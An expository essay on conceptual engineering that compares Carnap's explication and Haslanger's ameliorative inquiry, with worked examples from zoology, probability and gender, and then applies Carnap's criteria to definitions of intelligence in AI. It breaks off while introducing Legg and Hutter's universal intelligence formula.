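# Carnap's explication and Haslanger's ameliorative inquiry as methods for defining AI terms

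## How Carnap replaces a vague concept with an exact one

Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing concepts and changing them to serve their purpose better. Here, a concept is a word together with the rules people follow in applying it, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. In 2000, the extension of "planet" had nine known members orbiting the Sun, but astronomers had no agreed definition of the word. Within a few years they had found more icy bodies like Pluto, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, and they could not say whether Eris was a tenth planet.

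One response to such a puzzle is to describe the concept people already have, usually by testing definitions against intuitions about cases. Philosophers call this conceptual analysis, and an analysis is wrong if it misreports the concept. The other response is to revise the concept, as the International Astronomical Union did with "planet" in 2006. Under its definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats as a model case, a planet orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto doesn't meet the third condition, but nobody had been mistaken in calling it a planet under the old rules.

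Philosophers and AI researchers now draw on two older methods to propose revisions of terms such as "intelligence", "fairness" and "AI safety". Rudolf Carnap's explication (1950) replaces an inexact concept with an exact one for a given use. In ameliorative inquiry, which Sally Haslanger developed from 2000 onwards, we ask what a concept should do for us and define it accordingly.

### Clarify first, then replace

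Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to meet the standards of the exact sciences. He wrote *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) to work out how evidence supports a theory. He explained his method, explication, in the first chapter, which is also available separately in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968). He called the inexact concept the explicandum and the exact concept proposed to replace it the explicatum.

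Explication begins with an informal clarification of the explicandum, the vague concept to be replaced. Someone explicating "salt" might say that she means the stuff in the kitchen, not all the compounds that chemists call salts. This only clarifies the explicandum; the explicatum, the exact concept that replaces it, would be "sodium chloride". Someone explicating "true" might say that he means the word as applied to statements, not to friends or democracies. By Carnap's test, this stage is finished when the term is clear enough for practical purposes, meaning that a listener can predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He thought philosophers constantly skipped this stage, trying to answer questions like "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" before anyone had settled what the question was about.

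The next step is to give explicit rules for using the explicatum, usually in a definition, though Carnap allowed other forms. He concluded that there is no exact standard for calling an explication correct, because a request for one always contains an inexact term, unlike a question such as "What is 3 times 5?" An explicatum can only be satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival, which separates explication from analysis. The philosopher of science Patrick Maher argues in *Explication Defended* (2007) that when an explication includes a definition, the definition stipulates what the new term means and therefore cannot be false. An explication can still fail if the person giving it confused two different concepts at the start, or if the new concept differs from the old in ways that stop it from serving the old one's purposes.

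How much of the vague concept's work the exact one has to take over depends on the task. Chemists, for example, write "NaCl" in the laboratory but still ask for "salt" at dinner. De Benedetto (2023) sees this dependence on a goal as the main difference between explication and most kinds of conceptual analysis, which look for the right account of a concept without asking what anyone wants it for.

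### Four requirements, and what happened to fish

Carnap required four things of an explicatum, each to a sufficient degree.

- **Similarity.** In most cases where people have used the explicandum, they can use the explicatum. He added that "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted".
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the explicatum are exact enough to place it in a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
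- **Fruitfulness.** The explicatum helps to formulate many general statements: empirical laws if the concept is empirical, theorems if it is logical.
- **Simplicity.** The definition, and the laws in which the concept figures, are as simple as the other requirements allow.

Carnap's main example is "fish". In its prescientific use the word meant roughly "animal that lives in water", which included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with another, which Carnap called Piscis to keep the two apart. It covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills, so it excludes whales and seals. Carnap held that the old belief that whales are fish was true under the old rules, and that zoology did not refute it. Zoologists changed a rule of language because of facts about animals.

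Zoologists could have defined a different concept just as exactly, one that included whales and stayed much closer to the ordinary use of "fish". They chose fruitfulness over similarity because cold-blooded, gill-breathing vertebrates share a great deal, whereas animals living in water have little else in common, so a zoologist can say little about all of them at once.

Carnap ranked only simplicity, which he placed below the other three requirements. Most commentators also rank fruitfulness highest, as Pinder (2017) reports in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*. In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) adds that a concept must first meet all four requirements well enough to be a candidate, and fruitfulness then determines which candidate to choose.

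Carnap later wrote that greater precision was the only essential requirement. But Georg Brun, a philosopher at Bern, noticed that the fish example doesn't support this. Even if Piscis had as many borderline cases as "fish", it would still be the better concept for zoology because of where it draws the line. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, therefore weakens the requirement so that the explicatum must be free of ambiguity and contradiction, and no vaguer than the concept it replaces. That seems right, and it discourages valuing a sharp definition for its own sake.

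### From warm to temperature

Carnap's other stock example is temperature. "Warm" is a classificatory concept, which sorts things into a few kinds. "Warmer than" is comparative and puts two things in order. Temperature is quantitative and assigns numbers to things. Such concepts often enter a language in that sequence, and each step allows finer description and, more importantly, more general laws.

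Temperature can serve as an explicatum for "warmer", which rests on how things feel to the skin. Similarity requires only that, in most cases, if x feels warmer than y, x has the higher temperature. An exception is a person who enters a mildly heated room from an overheated one, and later enters it from the cold. The room will feel warmer the second time, even if the thermometer reading is the same. People still trust the thermometer and say that the room only seemed warmer, which means that they now use the everyday word in its scientific sense.

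The converse does not hold even in most cases. Two baths can differ by a tenth of a degree and feel the same. One could define temperature so that things have the same temperature whenever they feel the same, which would be closer to the explicandum. But that concept would be awkward to use. Imperceptible differences add up, so x could have the same temperature as y, and y the same as z, while x was plainly hotter than z. Physicists prefer the concept that appears in the gas laws.

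However, a concept is not useful just because it is defined numerically. Carnap recalled quantities in psychology that researchers had defined exactly, by describing a test, and later dropped because the scores did not figure in any laws. In such cases he advised falling back on a comparative concept. If people could see mercury expand but could not measure by how much, they could still define "warmer" by the expansion, and that would be a perfectly good explicatum.

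### Probability: one word, two concepts, many measures

Carnap built the method for a harder case, the concept of probability. The word "probability" has at least two prescientific uses. One is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which Carnap took to be a logical relation between statements. Another is the long-run frequency of a property, which is established by observation. He thought a long quarrel between schools of probability came from confusing these two explicanda, and that each needed its own explicatum.

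The mathematical axioms of probability do not suffice to explicate degree of confirmation, because they leave almost all the values open. Maher makes this point against critics who take the axioms themselves for the explicatum. A small example shows how Carnap fills in the values. Let F mean "is white", and let a and b be two swans. This world has four possible complete descriptions, which Carnap called state descriptions. A measure gives each a weight before any evidence comes in.

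| State description | Equal weights | Carnap's m* |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are both white | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| only a is white | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| only b is white | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| neither is white | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The probability of Fb given Fa is the weight of "both white" divided by the total weight of the descriptions in which a is white. With equal weights, that is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2. Fb already had a probability of 1/2 before anyone looked at a, so seeing one white swan doesn't change the probability that the next one is white. That probability is still 1/2 after a thousand white swans.

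The measure m* gives equal weight to each possible *number* of white swans (two, one or none), then divides the third for exactly one white swan equally between the two ways of having one. The probability of Fb given Fa is now 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. If all n swans observed so far are white, the probability that the next is white is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten swans.

Both measures are exact, since each fixes every value, and equal weighting is, if anything, simpler than m*. The case for m* therefore rests on the other two of the four requirements, similarity and fruitfulness. Equal weighting makes past cases irrelevant to future ones. It fails badly on similarity, because people who speak of evidence supporting a prediction assume that past cases do bear on future ones. It is also unfruitful, because no theorem about learning from experience follows from it.

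They do not single out 2/3. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 also treat the two swans alike but yield 4/5, and the ordinary notion of support gives no reason to prefer one value to the other. The result also depends on the vocabulary. If we add a second predicate G, such as "is male", which has nothing to do with colour, two swans can fall into four kinds in ten different tallies. m* assigns each tally a weight of 1/10. Three of the ten make both swans white, so the probability of Fb given Fa is 3/10 divided by 1/2, which is 3/5 instead of 2/3. In 1950 Carnap still aimed at a single confirmation measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, his later work dealt with ever larger classes of measures.

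The attempt also helped separate two senses of "E confirms H". It can mean that H is highly probable given E, or that E makes H more probable than it was. Under m*, the first white swan raises the probability of Fb from 1/2 to 2/3, so it confirms Fb in the second sense, but not in the first if "highly" means above 0.9. Carnap admitted in the second edition of his book that he had not always kept the two senses apart. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a set of plausible-looking principles about confirmation implies that everything confirms everything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this result depends on mixing principles about one sense with principles about the other.

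### Where the requirements come under strain

In the fish case, giving up some similarity made the concept more fruitful and did little harm. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict in general. An explication is worth having if it yields results that the old concept could not, or could only with much more difficulty. Anything new in those results must come from a difference between the two concepts. But the larger the difference, the weaker the claim that the results concern what people were asking about. No formula determines how much similarity to give up for a given gain in fruitfulness. Jonah Schupbach, whose distinction Pinder adopts, separates explicators who want as much similarity as fruitfulness allows from those who want as much fruitfulness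 as similarity allows. Both approaches are reasonable, and they can lead to different concepts.

Fruitfulness has its own difficulty, because Carnap tied it to the number of general statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any law yields endless others by trivial changes. For example, "every Piscis has gills" yields "every Piscis has gills or feathers". Counting laws therefore doesn't help unless someone first says which laws matter. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of biology whom Pinder cites, instead asks whether a concept helps to answer significant questions, which may be practical ones. This criterion is better but less neutral, since people disagree about which questions are significant. It also brings Carnap's method closer to that of Haslanger, whose purposes are openly political.

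As for similarity, the obvious measure would be overlap of extensions, and it fails on Carnap's own favourite cases. Mathematicians explicate the number two as a set, but Zermelo and von Neumann chose different sets, and Brun observes that the number cannot be identical with both. W. V. Quine found a way round this in *Word and Object* (1960). His example is the ordered pair, in which (x, y) differs from (y, x) unless x and y are the same. What is an ordered pair, really? Quine thought the question idle. Mathematicians need pairs for one job, which a single condition states:

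if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w.

Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}} meets this condition. The pair (1, 2) becomes {{1}, {1, 2}} and the pair (2, 1) becomes {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets, as they should be. Any other definition that meets the condition works equally well. On this reading, which Carnap accepted in 1963, similarity becomes a list of functions that the new concept has to perform. One can then check an explicatum against the list, but somebody still has to write it, and for most concepts the list is longer and more disputed than for ordered pairs.

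Theoretical computer science offers one case where the list is easy to write and one where it is not. An effective procedure is one that a person could carry out with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. In the 1930s several logicians defined this notion exactly, in quite different ways. Their definitions all picked out the same class of problems, which are the ones that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time) can solve. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, count this as a rare success. They study *feasible* computation, the kind that finishes in a reasonable time. The standard explicatum is the class P, the problems that a machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the length of the input.

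P is an attractive definition of feasibility because it stays the same under reasonable changes of machine, and because combining feasible procedures in ordinary ways gives procedures that are still in P. But P also includes procedures that need n to the power of 100 steps, which nobody will ever run on any but the smallest inputs. Ladha and colleagues reply that almost all the problems of real interest in P have low powers, which they acknowledge is an empirical argument. Other mismatches are harder to dismiss. Specialists in property testing, who judge huge inputs from small samples, count even reading the whole input as infeasible. Conversely, most people would call computing the nth Fibonacci number feasible, since it takes only repeated addition. But if n is written in binary, the answer has exponentially more digits than the input, so merely writing it down takes more than polynomial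 time.

Ladha and colleagues conclude that the general considerations make P a plausible explicatum for "feasible" but not a conclusive one. Carnap claimed that explicata are never correct. Strictly speaking, this also applies to explicata for "effective procedure", but independent attempts to define that concept all produced equivalent definitions, which leaves little to choose between. There is a real choice about how to define "feasible", because what people mean by it depends on what they are trying to do.

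### Strawson's objection

The doubts so far concern how to explicate well. Strawson, who practised philosophy by describing ordinary language, doubted that explication could solve philosophical problems at all. He set out his argument in a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy. Pinder reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Typical philosophical problems arise from concepts that people use outside science: in law courts, in judging one another, in saying how things look and feel.
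2. To solve such a problem, one has to find the faulty step in the reasoning and also explain why that step looked sound.
3. A concept designed for science serves fewer purposes than the everyday concept, and with those purposes gone the problem no longer arises.
4. Making a problem disappear in this way explains nothing about the original reasoning.

Therefore, Strawson concluded, someone who answers with a scientific explicatum has changed the subject.

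Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to have the better claim, and nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate seems to be neither. If we replace "is warm" with "has a high temperature", the argument fails, because a thermometer will show who is mistaken. But Jessica and Luke were puzzled about warmth, and they still do not know what was wrong with the original argument or why it was persuasive.

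An explicator might respond by building a concept much closer to the everyday one. Strawson anticipated this response. He argued that to apply the new concept to the original puzzle, she would have to say exactly how it resembles the old one and how it differs. That requires describing ordinary usage, and the description, rather than the new concept, would then resolve the puzzle.

Carnap replied in the same volume. He said there is no sharp boundary between everyday and scientific language, so there is none between the problems that explication may address and those it may not. People often believe they have mastered an everyday concept when they have not, and some of their puzzles arise because the concept is imprecise. Carnap thought a better language was right to dissolve such puzzles. He compared natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes. A bacteriologist who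 needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use the knife properly.

The comparison misses the point. As Maher says, the bacteriologist's problem was never about the knife, whereas the philosopher Strawson has in mind is asking about the ordinary concepts the knife stands for. Maher defends explication differently, as a way to find out whether an ordinary sentence is true: one constructs an exact counterpart, determines whether it is true, and applies the result to the original sentence. He applies this method to a familiar claim about evidence, that finding an F which is also G raises the probability that all F are G. Trying to state the claim exactly shows that it is incomplete, because the answer depends on what else one already knows. With no background evidence, the exact counterpart is provably false, and Maher argues that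 the proof still makes sense when translated back into ordinary terms.

Schroeder and Preston (2019) reply with a dilemma in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*. If the exact concept differs much from the ordinary one, a proof about the exact concept does not carry over to the ordinary one. If it differs little, one could have argued in ordinary terms from the start. This is an objection to carrying proofs back to the ordinary concept. It has much less force against the discovery that the original question was incomplete, because that discovery holds however much the two concepts differ. Schroeder and Preston would say that philosophers can keep such a discovery in their notebooks, but that objection is about what to publish.

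Carnap and Strawson disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Strawson granted that scientists may replace a prescientific concept for scientific purposes, and that a constructed concept can be "of great help" to philosophers as an object of comparison. Carnap granted that an explicatum replaces the ordinary concept only in contexts that call for it, and that ordinary words keep their many other uses. Whether Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject still applies depends on what someone wanted to know. Brun illustrates this with the word "berry", which botanists define so that it covers bananas and aubergines but not strawberries. A cook who asked for berries and got an aubergine could fairly say that the botanist had changed the subject, but a botanist classifying fruits could not. Brun concedes that Strawson's objection holds when the everyday concept is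 itself the thing under study.

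## How Haslanger redefines a concept by its purpose

Strawson objected that a concept built for science cannot solve problems that arise from everyday concepts. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, set out to revise everyday concepts themselves for political reasons. She began by separating three questions that people ask with the words "What is X?"

Haslanger's example is the question "What is knowledge?" Someone with a conceptual project answers it with conceptual analysis, a description of the concept people already have. Someone with a descriptive project wants to know what kind of thing, if any, people pick out when they talk about knowledge. They start from clear examples, such as a child's knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4 and a scientist's knowledge that E = mc², and investigate what the examples have in common, perhaps with help from cognitive science (Haslanger, *What Are We Talking About?*,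 2005). Someone with an analytical project asks why we need a concept of knowledge at all, and which concept would meet that need best. In 2005 Haslanger renamed this project "ameliorative", because "analytical" was already a name for most English-speaking philosophy.

In an ameliorative inquiry, we ask first what a concept is for, then whether that purpose is legitimate, and then which concept would best serve our legitimate purposes. The answer may be the concept we have, a revised one, or none. The second question matters because a concept can serve an illegitimate purpose well. For example, a racial classification may be a very efficient way to exclude people. Ordinary usage carries some weight, but neither usage nor empirical research settles the definition, because it is partly a stipulation about what we need to think about.

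Haslanger thought it too easy to say that every concept has the same purpose, which is to let us state truths. There are endless truths about the contents of any room, and most are of no interest. A theorist has to select the ones that bear on the question being asked, and so has to specify that question.

### The definition of "woman"

Haslanger wanted accounts of gender and race that would be "effective tools in the fight against injustice", and she listed four concerns. The accounts should help identify and explain lasting inequalities, including those sustained by social forces that are mistaken for biological ones. They should allow for differences among women and the way sexism combines with race and class. They should help trace gender in areas not obviously concerned with sex, such as art, science and law. They should also take seriously the agency of women and people of colour.

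She used "female" for a sex and "woman" for a social position. On her definition, S is a woman if and only if S meets three conditions:

1. People regularly observe or imagine that S has bodily features which they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. In the dominant ideology of S's society, these features mark S as someone who ought to occupy social positions that are in fact subordinate.
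3. Meeting the first two conditions contributes to S's systematic subordination in some respect, such as economic, legal or political.

A man is someone whose supposed male features bring systematic privilege in the same way. Haslanger left "ideology" loosely defined, but she had in mind the widely shared and often unspoken ideas that people use to justify how they treat one another.

Suppose employers keep passing over Maria for promotion. They see that she is female, they assume females will put children first and so belong in junior jobs, and she earns less as a result. She meets all three conditions even if she cannot have children, because the first condition depends on what people suppose about her body.

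Haslanger did not match the conditions to her four concerns, but most of the matches are easy to see. The condition about bodily features serves the concern with inequality, since it separates subordination by sex from subordination by class or age. The condition about ideology serves the same concern by tracing subordination to beliefs about what bodies imply. It also serves the concern with art, science and law, where such beliefs circulate. The words "in fact" matter in this condition because a society may describe a subordinate position as honoured or protected. The condition about subordination "in some respect" serves the concern with difference, since a rich white woman and a poor Black woman can both meet it even if their lives have little else in common.

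None of the conditions serves the concern with agency. Haslanger came to that through her choice of word, as explained below.

Because people are treated differently in different settings, Haslanger also defined what it is to *function* as a woman or a man in a particular context. In the United States, for example, a man can be a target for police violence because he is Black and male. In that context he does not function as a man, because being male brings him no privilege, but he does not function as a woman either, because the features that mark him for this treatment are male.

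Her account of race has the same structure. A group is a race in a given context if people take its members' bodily features as evidence of ancestry in some region, and if this marks them for subordination or privilege. By this definition, Italians and the Irish were once races in the United States but no longer are. She suggested the word "ethnicity" for similar groups without a place in a hierarchy.

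### Females who are not women, and women the definition leaves out

On Haslanger's definition, any females whom nobody subordinates because of their sex are not women, though she doubted that there are many. Such a case would refute a conceptual analysis, but she denied that it was a counterexample to her definition, because she wanted a category for feminist politics, and females who escape oppression don't belong in it. She also accepted that feminism should aim for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females.

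This reply means that the definition should be judged by its usefulness, and Louise Antony, who shares most of Haslanger's views about gender, doubts that it is useful. In *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, Antony (2024) argues that if "woman" meant a subordinated person, "women are subordinated" would be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and of no political interest. A feminist can still make the interesting claim by saying that nearly all females meet the three conditions, which requires evidence. But she can no longer use the familiar words to make her point to people who haven't read the definition.

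Another worry is that any definition of "woman" sets a norm. Its author has to choose whose experiences count, and readers who want to be "real" women may try to conform. Haslanger replied that every theory selects some facts, so it is better to select them by stated values. She also doubted that many people would aspire to her definition, since it describes an oppressed person. She hoped that readers who recognised themselves in it would "refuse to be gendered man or woman", which was how she meant to serve the concern with agency. She also defined "gender" broadly enough to include positions without hierarchy, so that people could still discuss what a just society should do about reproductive differences.

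The most damaging objection concerns trans women, people categorised as male at birth who later identify as women. In *Amelioration and Inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) starts from the premises that trans women are women and that a feminist definition should respect this. She then applies Haslanger's definition to four situations.

| How others regard a trans woman | Does she function as a woman? |
|---|---|
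| She does not present as a woman, and they see a man | No |
| She presents as a woman, but they see a man pretending | No, even if they subordinate her |
| They accept her as a woman because they suppose that she has female bodily features | Yes, if this leads to some subordination |
| They accept her as a woman because she presents as one, whatever her body is like | No, even if they subordinate her as a woman |

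Haslanger's definition counts someone as a woman only if she functions as one most of the time. It therefore excludes every trans woman whom people do not usually assume to have female bodily features. Haslanger could not dismiss this exclusion as she had dismissed the exclusion of females who are not subordinated, because many trans women are severely oppressed.

Jenkins rejects the reply that Haslanger was only describing an unjust system and that being left out of a subordinate class is no loss. Haslanger treated gender as a social class as the core phenomenon and explained gender identity in relation to it, so trans women outside the class would be women only in a secondary sense. Changing the bodily condition to "people suppose that S has a female gender identity" does not help, since someone whom everybody takes for a man would still not meet it. Jenkins concludes that feminists need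 two concepts of equal standing, gender as a class that others impose and gender as an identity that a person lives.

She keeps the ameliorative method, however, and blames the way Haslanger applied it. What "we" need from a concept depends on who "we" are. If the inquirers picture only feminists who are not trans, they will miss some of the goals from the start. Respect for people's gender identity fits well within Haslanger's own concern with agency.

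In 2020 Haslanger conceded that her definitions "problematically excluded some women from being counted as women". Pinder (2022), in *Is Haslanger's ameliorative project a successful conceptual engineering project?*, quotes this concession but thinks the definitions still work as theoretical terms. A theoretical term can pick out one aspect of a phenomenon, and Haslanger's definitions reveal the ideology that subordinates females, though not the ideology that harms trans people. Pinder calls this a limitation and says it may be inappropriate to use the definitions at present. His defence works only if Haslanger was not proposing a definition for general use.

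### What "tardy" means on a Wednesday

By 2005 Haslanger suspected that her definitions were less revisionary than they looked. Her example was her son's school, where pupils were officially tardy if they arrived after the 8:25 bell. One morning when the two of them were running late, her son told her not to worry, because nobody was ever tardy on Wednesdays. On Wednesdays his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after first period, and she marked pupils present if they arrived before then.

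The official rule gives the *manifest* concept, the one people think they are applying. The teacher's practice gives the *operative* concept, the one that actually governs how they apply the word. The *target* concept is the one they ought to use, given their legitimate purposes. Haslanger did not work out a target concept of tardiness, but if the point of marking pupils tardy is to stop them missing lessons, a child who arrives two minutes after the bell, while the others are still hanging up their coats, should not count as tardy. The school would then have reason to change both its rule and its practice.

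The three concepts can also coincide. If the target concept turns out to be the operative one, an ameliorative inquiry could reveal what a word already means. Haslanger relied on externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on the world outside speakers' heads. People used "water" for H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry, because their examples of water were H₂O. She applied the same idea to social categories. If the people we call women share a social position, "woman" may refer to that position, even if most speakers believe it refers to a biological kind.

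In 2000, Haslanger declined to claim that her definitions captured what talk of gender is "really" about. In 2005, she wrote that accounts of race and gender as social might be "news, but not conceptual revision". In a 2006 passage that Pinder quotes, she said that her approach "is not to propose a new meaning, but to reveal an existing one".

The same examples usually belong to more than one type, and externalism alone doesn't determine which type a word refers to. Most of the people we call women, for instance, share both biological features and a social position. Haslanger suggested that, by default, we might choose the type with the most objective unity, but a biologist could accept this test and pick females. People can also disagree about which cases are examples and which are mistakes. Haslanger described a rule at MIT that students may receive an "incomplete" only if they have submitted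 80 per cent of the work, and asked readers to suppose that lecturers often ignore it. Strict colleagues might say that incompletes given against the rule were errors, while lenient ones might say that the practice shows what an incomplete is.

Antony agrees that there is a fact about what our concept of woman picks out, and thinks it may well be a social role. But she argues that this fact makes amelioration either unnecessary or impossible. If the concept already refers to the role, nobody needs to revise it, and if it refers to something else, nobody can revise it by deciding to, because they would have to use the old concept to form the intention. People can change what words mean, though, because those meanings are conventions. Legislators changed what "marriage" and "rape" cover in law, and could do the same for "woman". Antony's argument depends on the theory that concepts are items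 in an innate language of thought. It has little force against ameliorative inquiry if a concept is a word together with the rules for applying it, because people can change those rules.

### Whether to keep the old word

If a new definition departs from ordinary use, its author has to decide whether to keep the old word. Haslanger proposed two conditions for keeping it. The semantic condition is that the word's central functions stay the same, for example because the new definition still helps to organise or explain the main phenomena people used the word to describe. The political condition is harder to state in general. Whether it is met depends on whether the goals of the change and the values behind them are acceptable, on the change's effects, including unintended ones, and on who is speaking to whom.

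Haslanger spent only a sentence on the semantic condition. Pinder supposes that she took it to be met, perhaps because her definitions pick out roughly the people we already call women and men. She defended keeping the words on political grounds, because they have a force that new ones would lack. A reader who learns that "women" in some technical sense are subordinate can dismiss the claim, but a reader who thinks of herself as a woman has to reconsider who she is. Haslanger did not insist on the words, though, and offered to use others if someone else was determined to have them. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Linguistic innovation for gender terms*, recommend the opposite course of keeping the concept of woman and replacing the word, to shed the word's harmful associations.

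In *Plain Language Politics*, a draft paper, Jessica Flanigan and Ryan Davis (2022) argue that reformers should leave the meanings of political words alone and make their case in terms whose meaning both sides share. They argue that redefining a word is superfluous if the new concept is close to the ordinary one, and that people will not adopt the new concept if it is far from the ordinary one. They also expect a backlash, because research in political psychology has found that people reject ideas they associate with the other side, and that moralised disputes are harder to settle. They predict that these findings apply to definitions, which the research supports only indirectly.

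Their more original argument is about equality. Educated speakers usually propose the new meanings, and other people face the consequences of getting them wrong. In one of their examples, a graduate called James corrects an older woman, Betty, for saying "illegal immigrant". Betty stops saying it in front of him, but her opinion of immigration does not change. James believes he has persuaded her, and neither learns what the other thinks.

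Flanigan and Davis discuss marital rape, the strongest case for the other side. In nineteenth-century England, a husband who forced sex on his wife had not legally raped her, because the concept of rape excluded forced sex within marriage. Flanigan and Davis reply that campaigners could have left the word alone and named a new crime, just as reformers gave married women property rights without redefining property. But a separate name might have implied a lesser wrong, and the point of the campaign was that the wrong was the same. Haslanger's semantic condition explains why extending the word was reasonable. "Rape" already served to condemn forced sex, and the exception for husbands interfered with that function. Her definition of "woman" has no such obvious basis in what speakers already accept, so the case for plain language is stronger against it. Flanigan and Davis concede that shared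 meanings may reflect an unjust status quo.

### Two methods or one?

Carnap judged an explicatum mainly by its fruitfulness, whereas Haslanger judged a definition by whether it serves the purposes that justify having the concept. Whether her definition of "woman" succeeds depends on what she was trying to do. Pinder argues that if she wanted people in general to use the word in her sense, she failed, and if she wanted only to reveal its existing meaning, she was not engineering a concept. He thinks she wanted to give readers theoretical terms that would make them notice injustice, and that she succeeded. Although this standard is modest, he grants that whether readers gained these terms is an empirical question.

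The methods also differ in who sets the purpose. Carnap could leave this to the relevant science, since zoologists broadly agree that they want to make general statements about animals. Haslanger put the word "our" in quotation marks when writing about "our" purposes because she expected people to contest them, and Jenkins's objection shows how much can depend on who sets them.

Still, Haslanger's procedure is close to Carnap's. In 2005 she linked hers to what Quine, drawing on Carnap, called explicative definition, which improves a term's meaning instead of just reporting it. She thought "ameliorative" was the better name for it. Her semantic condition also resembles Quine's treatment of the ordered pair, where a new definition is acceptable if it serves the old one's purpose. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, conclude that scientific and moral revisions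 of concepts differ in their ends but not their methods. They count both as amelioration, and explication as one of many ways to improve a concept for science. That seems right, except that Carnap gives an explicator four requirements to look for, whereas an ameliorative inquirer first has to defend a purpose, and may find that the concept should be abandoned.

The label "conceptual engineering" came later and now covers both methods. Carnap is a precursor because he described a general procedure for replacing concepts, with criteria for comparing the candidates. Haslanger extended revision to concepts that guide how people live, and required the inquirer to assess the concept's purpose too. Veit and Browning attribute much of the recent interest in conceptual engineering to her influence.

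Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that both explication and ameliorative inquiry can serve social reform. Veit and Browning report that she sees an implicit commitment to Enlightenment values such as emancipation and freedom in explication, which fits Carnap's politics. Veit and Browning themselves follow the more usual view that explication refines concepts for science, and they stress that scientific and moral aims often conflict.

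One of Veit and Browning's examples comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Doctors once had a precise concept of "battered child syndrome". As "child abuse" came to cover more kinds of mistreatment, it became more useful for condemning them but less useful for scientific generalisation. In other cases, people need a single concept for both purposes. Animal scientists have disagreed about whether farmers should keep pigs in sow stalls, which are narrow individual pens. Both sides measured welfare but defined it differently, so one endorsed the stalls and the other rejected them. Veit and Browning recommend asking what each definition is for before choosing between them. But they also think that science and ethics should often share one concept of welfare, because legislators and farmers rely on welfare measurements when deciding how to treat animals.

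## Explication applied to intelligence and fairness in AI

Researchers who compare AI systems with one another, or with people, define "intelligence" in different ways, as animal scientists do with "welfare". In 2019 the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed judging these definitions by criteria adapted from Carnap's four requirements: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) follows Wang and applies the requirements to six definitions. Chen wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we compare two people, two machines, or a person and a machine.

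### Six definitions of intelligence

Chen adapts two of the requirements. He takes exactness to mean, among other things, that the words in a definition apply in the same sense to people and machines. "Memory" fails because we can add more of it to a computer but not to a person. Only later research can show whether a concept was fruitful, so Chen looks for two early signs of fruitfulness: researchers can test for intelligence, so defined, at a reasonable cost, and whoever does better on the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it. He rejects any definition that falls badly short on any one of the four requirements.

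| Intelligence as | In its favour, according to Chen | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| IQ scores | Exact wording, easy to test, fruitful in research on people | Excludes infants and animals; AI systems may have trained on similar questions |
| Complex problem solving | Simple, and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" means different things for different test-takers |
| Reward optimisation | Simple, and fruitful in machine learning | Favours greed over patience; human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
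| Environmental adaptation | Simple, and popular with experts | Includes bacteria; nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiency | Testable, and results carry over to real situations | Children often learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
| Prediction | Simple, testable, and results carry over | Includes weather-forecasting systems; leaves out acting on a prediction |

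Chen thinks prediction is the best of the six definitions. But by this definition, two people who foresee rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. His own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. Prediction includes unprompted planning and quick reactions, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. To benefit, an agent has to think of possible actions and judge how good their outcomes would be.

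Chen suggests testing this in simulated worlds, where people and machines can receive the same information. For example, a laundry robot would predict the best time to hang out the washing, and testers would check how wet the clothes were at the end. He concludes, by argument rather than by running such tests, that the AI agents now in wide use are not intelligent in his sense.

Chen's objection to reward optimisation also applies to the new component, "benefit". He pointed out that a person may play a puzzle game for fun while a machine plays only for points, so their scores don't show which of them is better at achieving its goals. Chen accepts some subjectivity because the everyday notion of intelligence contains it too, but this defends the definition's similarity to that notion, not its exactness. He argues that the definition is exact because it fits human prediction closely, but this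 too is a point about similarity.

### An exact measure that nobody can compute

Chen's objections to environmental adaptation concern definitions in words. One of these comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

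The terms have the following meanings.

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a computable rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next.
- E is the set of all such environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
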